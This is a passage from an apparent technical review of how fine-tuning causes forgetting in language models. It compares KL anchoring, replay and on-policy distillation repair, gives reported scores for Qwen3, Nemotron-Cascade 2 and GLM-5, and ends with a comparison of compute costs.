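| SFT on attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Anchoring | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| SFT on known facts only | | 95.8 |

Compared with SFT, anchoring raised retention of known facts by 12.8 points and lowered learning of new ones by 1.2 points. Training on known facts alone caused little forgetting, so most of the forgetting came from learning new facts. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the known facts was about 85% after SFT and about 95% after anchoring.

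It may seem odd that a model can learn a fact while a penalty holds it to the predictions of a copy that doesn't know it. For a single next token with right answer $a$, and leaving out a temperature setting, the two losses balance at

$$p(v) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[v = a] + \lambda\,q(v)}{1+\lambda},$$

where $q$ is the frozen copy's prediction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the copy gives the right answer 2% and a wrong one 60%. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained model gives them 51% and 30%, so it has learned the fact. With $\lambda = 2$, it gives them 35% and 40%, so its preferred answer is still wrong. In the experiments, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.5 reduced forgetting but made learning the new facts take considerably longer.

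Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 Alpaca instructions, which is closer to alignment training. A judge preferred its replies 38.8% of the time before training, 50.5% after SFT and 52.3% after anchoring. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with SFT but rose to 85.2% with anchoring. The researchers measured preference at epoch 4 and accuracy at the end of training, so the alignment gain and the capability change come from different checkpoints.

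In another experiment on why the forgetting happens, the researchers taught the model up to a million invented facts about places. Accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", but by at most 4 when they had random codes instead. In a model of this size, interference between similar items thus seems to matter more than limited capacity. Safety training may be especially prone to this interference because many harmful and harmless requests are worded similarly.

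In the main experiment, the model contributed only its frozen copy's predictions and none of the training text, so anchoring can reduce forgetting with entirely off-policy data. Anchoring may not always work this well, since Padmanabhan and colleagues got inconsistent results from adding a KL penalty to SFT.

### Repair after the damage

Thinking Machines continued training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents to build an assistant that knew them. To protect instruction following, it added general chat prompts paired with answers written by Qwen3-8B. These answers preserved chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, but instruction following still fell below its original level with every mixture. Training with LoRA taught the model less about the company and still caused forgetting.

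It then added a repair stage using on-policy distillation. The partly damaged model answered chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B acted as the teacher, scoring each token of the answers. This stage used no company documents.

| Stage | Company knowledge, % | Instruction following, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
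| The 70/30 model after repair | 41 | 83 |

Replay prevented most of the loss, and repair recovered 4 of the remaining 6 points. The knowledge score also rose by 5 points. Thinking Machines attributes this increase to transfer from chat skills, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better can use its knowledge better.

The choice of prompts matters because the teacher has never seen the documents. If the prompts had asked about the company, the student would have learned to imitate the teacher's guesses. Similarly, a developer could try to repair an alignment tax by using the model from before safety training as a teacher on mathematics prompts, but using it on harmful prompts would undo the refusals.

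The experiment doesn't show that repair needs fresh rollouts. Showing that would require a comparison with SFT after the document training, using the original model's stored answers to the same prompts. Thinking Machines also doesn't report trying to repair the documents-only model, which had lost 40 points and would have been a harder test.

### On-policy distillation in released models

Developers of released models use on-policy distillation both to teach skills and to restore them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using it to pass skills from large models to small ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on an NVIDIA model, and *GLM-5* (2026) describe a use closer to repair, in which the teachers are earlier versions of the same model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists more cases, including DeepSeek-V4.

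| Model | Place in training | Teachers | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen3 models | Last, after SFT on the teachers' answers | Two larger Qwen3 models | Transfer skills cheaply |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Midway, after two RL stages | Its own earlier checkpoints | Rebalance skills and recover losses |
| GLM-5 | Last, after several RL stages | Its own earlier checkpoints | Recover skills lost in earlier stages |
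| DeepSeek-V4 | In place of an RL stage that merged specialists | Several specialist models | Combine their skills |

The need for repair suggests that on-policy training does not prevent all forgetting over a long series of stages. NVIDIA's RL stages sample new answers from the current model for every update, yet the developers saw noticeable swings in different abilities. Some RL on checkable tasks shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt mathematics, and RLHF could weaken instruction following. *GLM-5* likewise warns that losses can accumulate when RL stages with different goals follow one another.

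No result in these reports isolates the effect of on-policy distillation on forgetting. The closest is in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, where distillation on mathematics alone raised the score on AIME25, a 30-problem competition, from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps. This returned the model to the level of its teacher, the checkpoint from before RL. GRPO reached 91.0 from the same start in 25 steps, so ordinary RL also recovered about half the loss. GLM-5's developers describe their repair stage but don't give scores from before and after it.

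The Qwen team also used replay in its larger models. After teaching them to reason, it ran SFT to add a mode that answers without reasoning, and mixed in reasoning examples that the model had written itself, to protect that ability. A stage of RL for instruction following, human preferences and other general skills came next. These are the scores of Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode:

| Test | After reasoning RL | After SFT with replay | After general RL |
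|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Instruction following | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* provides a rare before-and-after measure of a small alignment tax in a widely used model. The two stages lowered scores by 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 in coding. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened specialised skills, and it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. The team reports no run without the model's own examples, so it is unclear how much those examples helped.

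### Compute costs

On-policy distillation can take much less compute or much more, depending on the method it is compared with. The last three rows of this table use results from earlier sections.

| Task | Alternative | Cost of on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding, Qwen3-8B | RL | One-tenth of the GPU hours |
| Mathematics, Thinking Machines | SFT on 2 million answers from a teacher | One-ninth to one-thirtieth of the computation |
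| New skills, SDFT | SFT on demonstrations | 2.5 times the computation |
| Refusals, Lee and colleagues | SFT on stored refusals | 12 times the hours |
| Sycophancy, Han and colleagues | SFT on stored answers | About 38 times the hours per run |

The savings in the first two rows come from replacing a large amount of other training. In the Qwen3 comparison, distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and gave better results than RL, which took 17,920. Thinking Machines estimated the compute needed for SFT by extrapolating from a run on 400,000 prompts. The saving is ninefold if the teacher's answers already exist and about thirtyfold if they still have to be generated.

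Safety datasets are usually much smaller, often only a thousand examples, so the last two rows are a better guide for safety training. Searching for the best learning rate widens the gap, because every run can reuse a stored file, whereas on-policy training has to sample again for each run.

Some of the extra compute is avoidable. The teacher scores each token separately, so the student doesn't have to finish its answers, and Thinking Machines suggests training on partial ones. Sampling only once per epoch, as Chen and colleagues did in Iterative-SFT, also saves compute.

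Using the model's outputs only for protection takes much less computation. A training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes (runs of the model without an update). Anchoring adds one forward pass by the frozen copy, or about a third more. Replay with a KL loss adds about the same at Marek and colleagues' default setting, where each replay batch is a quarter the size of the new-task batch. The developer also has to generate the replay text, but only once.

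Repair can also require few sampled answers. NVIDIA's distillation stage converged within about 50 steps of 512 answers each, or about 25,600 answers. The two RL stages before it used about 250 steps of 2,048 answers each, or about 512,000, so the repair needed about 5% as many.
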